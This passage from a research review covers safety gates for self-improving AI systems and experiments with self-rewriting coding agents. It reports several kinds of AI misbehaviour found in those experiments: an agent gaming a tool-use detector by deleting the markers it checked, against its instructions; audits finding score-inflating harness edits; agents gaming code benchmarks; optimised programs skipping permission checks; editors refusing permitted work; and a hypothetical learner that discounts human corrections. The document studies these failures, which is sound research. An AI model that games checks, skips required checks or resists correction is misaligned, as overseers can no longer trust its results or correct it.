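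The theorem concerns all the models the system could reach through its own rule for accepting edits. If the capacity of this collection has an upper limit, enough data will bring the learner's error close to that of the best model in the collection, whatever the data's distribution. If the capacity has no limit, no amount of data is enough to guarantee this for every distribution. The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

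From this they derive a two-gate rule, which accepts an edit only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the model's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Under their assumptions, each accepted edit then lowers the true error with high probability. This is consistent with the falling true score in the ten-task example, because the result assumes validation data from the same distribution on which the system will be judged, and the timed test in that example systematically missed part of what mattered.

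The theorem is about whether a system can learn, not whether it is safe. A controller with only one adjustable number has very little capacity, but it still hits the wall if that number is x = 1. The theorem's assumption about the data is also hard for a controller to meet, because its actions affect which situations it encounters.

The same researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin, try to connect the two subjects in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They argue that a self-modifying system is safe only if people can still correct it after its edits. One of their examples is a learner that gradually gives less weight to human corrections while its performance on the task keeps improving. It passes every test of its present behaviour, but each correction changes it less than the one before. This risk is consistent with the realistic agents' resistance to changes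 in their goals. However, they are arguing about what safety should mean, and no theorem shows that a cap on capacity would keep a system correctable.

### Gates that sometimes make mistakes

Practical gates are often statistical and sometimes accept a bad change, so their error rate must keep falling for the total risk over endless updates to stay limited. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asked whether such a gate can keep accepting useful changes indefinitely.

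Suppose the gate gives each proposed change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres one standard deviation apart. A stricter threshold lets through fewer unsafe changes but also fewer safe ones. The table shows the best that any threshold can do if the chances of accepting an unsafe change, added up over all the updates, may not exceed 1:

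| Number of updates | Chance of accepting an unsafe change | Chance of accepting a safe change | Safe changes accepted, if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

With 10,000 times as many updates, the gate accepts fewer than ten times as many safe changes. Scrivens proves more generally that if the error rate at update n falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, the expected number of accepted safe changes stays finite, however long the system runs. The proof requires the scores of safe and unsafe changes to overlap in a particular way.

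Scrivens states exceptions to the theorem. An error rate that falls more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), still has a finite total, and a gate using it might keep accepting safe changes forever. The theorem also doesn't apply if safe and unsafe changes never get similar scores, and it may not apply if the parameters take only discrete values. For a hundred updates with a generous allowance for risk, an ordinary gate may be good enough.

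### Clipping with a proof

Scrivens proposes a different gate, which accepts a new controller only if its parameters lie close to those of a controller already known to be safe. The permitted distance is

r = m / L.

Here m is the safety margin, the smallest distance between the safe controller's path and any obstacle. L is again a Lipschitz constant, so the path shifts by at most L for each unit of change in the parameters. If the parameters change by less than r, the path shifts by less than m, so it can't reach an obstacle.

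This method is a form of clipping that comes with a proof. The range applies to the parameters as a whole, and the calculation links it to what the engineers care about. The gate rejects a controller outside the range, but moving it to the nearest point just inside would be equally safe. Because the range stays centred on the original safe controller, small updates can't add up to a large change, which can happen in PPO.

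Scrivens (2026) tested the idea in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* on a neural controller with 240 parameters, which steers a simulated robot among three round obstacles. The best controller in a random search had a margin of 0.326, and L was 44.57, so r was 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073. If all 240 parameters change by the same amount, each can change by less than 0.0005. The gate accepted all 500 small random changes, and none was unsafe.

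However, an accepted change does not necessarily improve the controller. In a separate run, Scrivens searched for better controllers within a larger range of about 0.04, and performance rose by about 3%, from 0.229 to 0.236.

The guarantee depends heavily on L, and in the main experiment L was an estimate. Scrivens tried 300 small changes and multiplied the largest observed effect by 2.5. If L is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds, as with the constants in SafeOpt. Scrivens also calculated L from the controller's equations, which gave much narrower ranges. In one comparison of controllers with 240 parameters, the range shrank from 0.026 to 0.0021. With 17,408 parameters, it was 0.00003.

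The guarantee also covers only the situations in which the engineers measured the margin. In the main experiment, these were 100 pairs of starting points and targets, with the obstacles in fixed positions. A different pair could lead the robot past an obstacle at a distance nobody had checked.

The system can get further than one range allows by moving to the edge of that range, measuring the margin and L again, and starting a new range there. Ten such rounds raised the robot's performance by about 10%. In the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, since faster routes tend to pass closer to obstacles. In a harder test with a simulated arm, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. This would have been impossible with a correct L and an accurate margin, so at least one of the estimates must have been wrong.

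Scrivens also applied the method while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Between full safety tests, the gate accepted any step that stayed within range. With a test of ten prompts, the model passed all 42 full tests. With a stricter test of 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 and did not meet the safety standard at the end. The gate avoided many full tests in both runs, but it can't make up for a weak test or a model that fails a good one.

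Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on verification and not on classification, but the comparison gave the new gate an easier test. The 18 classifier set-ups that failed were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, while the new gate was tested on changes of 0.00033. At a standard deviation of 0.01, where about 19% of changes are safe, the new gate would accept fewer than one in a million. The two approaches are also more alike than the conclusion suggests, because the new gate is itself a yes-or-no rule. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem requires safe and unsafe controllers to overlap, and the region around a safe controller contains no unsafe ones.

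A single author wrote both papers, and most of the experiments use small simulated controllers. The basic argument for r = m/L is short and sound, so the main uncertainty is whether engineers can find a trustworthy L that still allows useful improvement.

The gate checks a list of numbers in a network whose structure stays fixed, so the proof does not cover a system that can add new code around the network. The system must also be unable to edit the gate's centre, radius and check, which are code as well.

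## Experiments with self-improving agents

Researchers have built several systems that rewrite their own code and accept changes based on test scores instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proven beneficial in practice. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent on some tasks and confuse it on others.

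### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program around it. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stay fixed, so only the program changes. Each of the 80 rounds works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores or few offspring have better odds, but every agent has some chance.
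2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

A new agent does not have to score higher than its parent. In the lineage that led to the best agent, two agents scored lower than their parents.

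The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the edits, or when the system kept only the latest agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not evolved with, the improved program solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original program. A successor described in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised a newer model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, again by changing only the code around the model.

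Some of these gains may come from extra search rather than better agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolving an agent's code with simpler methods that use more computation per task, on a comparable budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, evolving the code did no better than the simpler methods, and the evolved code generalised poorly. But on two other benchmarks, evolving code for one specific task beat a search baseline by 80% and 11%.

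### A test on false claims of tool use

The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool, when its input grew long. One log listed six passing tests that had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that such logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent then wrongly concluded that its changes had passed their tests.

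Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this problem. The agent's program added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. A detector searched the model's ordinary text for the same markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2, and earned the second point only if there were no false claims and the model used tools in every call.

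After 150 rounds, one agent had legitimately scored 1.67 by keeping better records of tool use and removing invented results from the text. Another had reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model could still invent results, but a rule that picked the highest score would have chosen this agent.

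The detector counted a missing marker in the agent's favor, and the agent's own code controlled whether the markers appeared. The agent and the detector were therefore not fully separated, even though the system hid the detector's code from the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code, but the researchers give no rates. Hiding the code seems to help, but it would be safer for the environment to record tool calls where the agent cannot edit the record. The researchers caught the exploit by tracing the perfect score through the archive, which keeps every change.

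### How common such exploits are

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to check the published runs of five systems for score-inflating edits, incomplete records and other breaches of the rules a run should follow. The model flagged problems in all five systems, and in more than half of the rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor Hyperagents. In those two systems, some problems from the first ten rounds were still present in the best agent at the end.

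The auditor makes mistakes, so these rates are rough. In a test with planted edits, it found 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. If a rewrite contained ten such harmless edits and the errors were independent, the auditor would flag at least one almost half the time. The planted harmless edits closely resembled the bad ones, though, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms.

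Gaming does not always increase as agents improve. AIDE², described earlier, accepts a rewrite only if it raises the score on data hidden from the agent being rewritten. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on a type of task not used for selection, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. They measured each program's speed on its own, then as part of training a real network, to see whether the gain survived. The original agent gamed the first measurement in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. An agent that engineers had developed by hand over two years did so in 39%. The fall from 55% to 32% is substantial, but the final agent and the hand-developed one differ by only about three cases.

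Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a reminder in the final agent's instructions that hidden data decides the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. The agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was useful, but an agent whose code can repair the scoring might also be able to damage it.

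*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes, for comparison, an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimise code. In that study, the measured score improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts on graphics-chip programs and 46.8% of attempts on algorithm problems.

### An optimisation that becomes unsafe

A program can also pass its tests legitimately and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that may act only with permission, which can change between requests. The programs return data from a user's session, write files inside an allowed folder, use tools under a limited approval, or act on a simulated user's consent.

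The environment records every protected action itself, so a program can't hide a violation by leaving it out of its output. A program that refuses everything also fails, because it has to complete the permitted work.

Language models edited the programs, and the models themselves stayed the same throughout. In most of the experiments, they proposed two new versions of a program in each generation, with instructions to reduce its running cost or tidy its code while keeping every permission rule.

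Suppose a full permission check takes 12 units of work, reading an approval's version number takes 1, and the action itself takes 1. A program that runs a full check before each of ten actions uses 130 units. Another program runs the full check once, stores the result, and reads the version number before each action, repeating the full check only if the number has changed. If it never changes, this program uses about 32 units. It is safe as long as the version number changes whenever the permission does.

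After four generations, the researchers introduced a new dependency in two forms. In one, an approval could depend on another approval further up a chain, and revoking the higher approval did not change the local version number. In the other, permission also depended on how a resource was classified. No earlier test had covered either form.

The experiment had 72 histories, 24 for each of three editors. With the new dependency, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, although they had passed every original test. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original program, which ran a full check every time, still worked in all 72 histories. The optimised programs had relied on stationarity, which the new dependency removed.

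### Stored scores and fresh ones

New tests exposed the unsafe programs, but the search sometimes kept using them. In another 48 histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source program search similar to AlphaEvolve. Both keep an archive of programs with their scores. When the researchers selected programs by stored scores, the same unsafe programs stayed in first place up to the hundredth edit in 22 of the 48 histories. Each of those 22 archives also contained a correct program.

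In one case, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108. It would have scored zero under the new rules, but its stored score had not been updated. The archive also held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, with lower stored scores. When the researchers rescored the archive, the search switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written any new code.

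The table compares the two approaches after 60 edits. The independent tests combined events in ways that had not occurred during editing or selection.

| Result in 48 histories | Stored scores | Rescored archive |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original test suite | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original test suite | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

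Rescoring can only find errors that the tests cover. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the version number, so the program then treated its old decision for request B as current.

The cart with weakened brakes could fail in the same way. Suppose an archive holds braking points of 2.05, 2.25 and 2.5 m. Braking at 2.05 m now sends the cart into the wall, but that controller still ranks first because of its old time. New test runs would put 2.25 m first, so the engineers would not have to search for another controller.

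Safety also depends on which programs the system rechecks. In the 72 earlier histories, rechecking only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Rechecking only the programs chosen to run left none on the original suite, even though editors still sometimes started from unsafe code. Whenever the rules or the machine change, engineers with limited testing capacity should therefore first recheck the programs that are about to run.

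### When no program passes

A common rule is to keep the current program unless a better one passes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, builds this rule into its formal model. The rule prevents unproven changes but assumes that the current program is acceptable.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and asked each of two editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for two new proposals per program. Both proposals failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In these 14 cases, returning to the original program always restored safety, and keeping the current one never did. This result was almost inevitable, because the current program had already failed and the original was known to be correct, but it illustrates that a gate can reject every bad proposal and still leave a bad program running.

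How often this happens depends on the editor. In a longer experiment, the keep rule left a rejected unsafe program running in 346 generations, 345 of which involved Qwen3 Coder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 66 of its histories with a correct program. Testing only the final programs would therefore have missed that 39 of these histories had been unsafe at some point, almost always while the gate still used only half of the tests.

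A program that passed earlier tests must also pass the current ones to be a good fallback. When the new dependency appeared, the latest program to have passed the full old test suite was unsafe in 20 of 72 histories.

In another experiment, a new rule required a receipt for each action, and every existing program failed, including the original. The researchers compared two policies, keeping the current program or pausing until a new one passed. The editors repaired 23 of 24 histories in one generation and the last in two. In that last history, the first policy left an unsafe program running for a generation, while the second paused it.

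Pausing works for software that writes files but may not be possible for a moving machine. The cart can brake, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its engineers would need a backup controller they have tested under current conditions.

Recovery also depends on which program the editor works on next. After six generations of repair on the 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe when editors started from the current program, compared with one when they started from the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all of the programs from either starting point. A system can run a safe fallback while its editor works on a different program, so engineers can choose which program to run separately from which one to edit.

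### What the checks cost

The main experiment followed 288 histories for 12 generations, with three weaker editors. The table shows the programs in use at the end. Savings are relative to the original program's running cost and exclude the cost of testing.

| Rule | Unsafe | Fully correct | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, with full tests only from generation 4 | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
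| Edit the original program, with full tests only from generation 4 | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as the program runs | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to a program that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |

The 60.9% in the first row overstates the benefit, because some of those programs saved money by skipping necessary checks. Blocking actions works like the safety filters described earlier. It prevented every violation, but 35 of the programs still left some of their permitted work undone.

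Testing lowers the total cost only if the programs get enough use. When each version handled a single batch of work, testing added more cost than the better programs saved. When each version handled 100 batches, the total cost including tests fell to 63% of the original program's cost if full tests were run from the start, and to 65% if a tested fallback was used.

### How far the results reach

These experiments changed the code around a language model, not the model itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights. Even *Hyperagents*, whose agents can edit the procedure that produces their edits, kept the models and the evaluation fixed. Its main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing parents, although the rule was changed in a preliminary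 trial.

The problems with stored scores and the keep rule come from how a system chooses what to run, so they would also affect a system that retrains its own weights, if it used the same rules. The failure rates are much less likely to carry over, since they varied widely between editors even in these small tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also evolved agents that handle airline and retail conversations, and found no evidence that unauthorised actions became more common over six generations.

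The remedies have more requirements than the selection rules. The experiments assumed tests that give correct results within the conditions they cover, permission rules set from outside, and, in most cases, a correct original program to return to. A system that changes its own learning could also make its editor worse. Restoring an old program would not repair the editor, so engineers would have to save earlier versions of both. Ren and colleagues trace this kind of reversal to the 1990s, when Schmidhuber developed a method that uses backtracking to undo self-modifications and sustain long-term gains in reward. However, a method that evaluates changes by reward can keep an unsafe change if it increases reward.

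Srikanth and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of replacing the editor, the agent that rewrites other agents. They gave the job to an agent that AIDE² had discovered and compared it with the hand-built editor, with three runs of each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so the new editor was not obviously worse, but three runs were too few to show whether either was better. The grades measured skill at research tasks, not whether the rewritten agents stayed safe.
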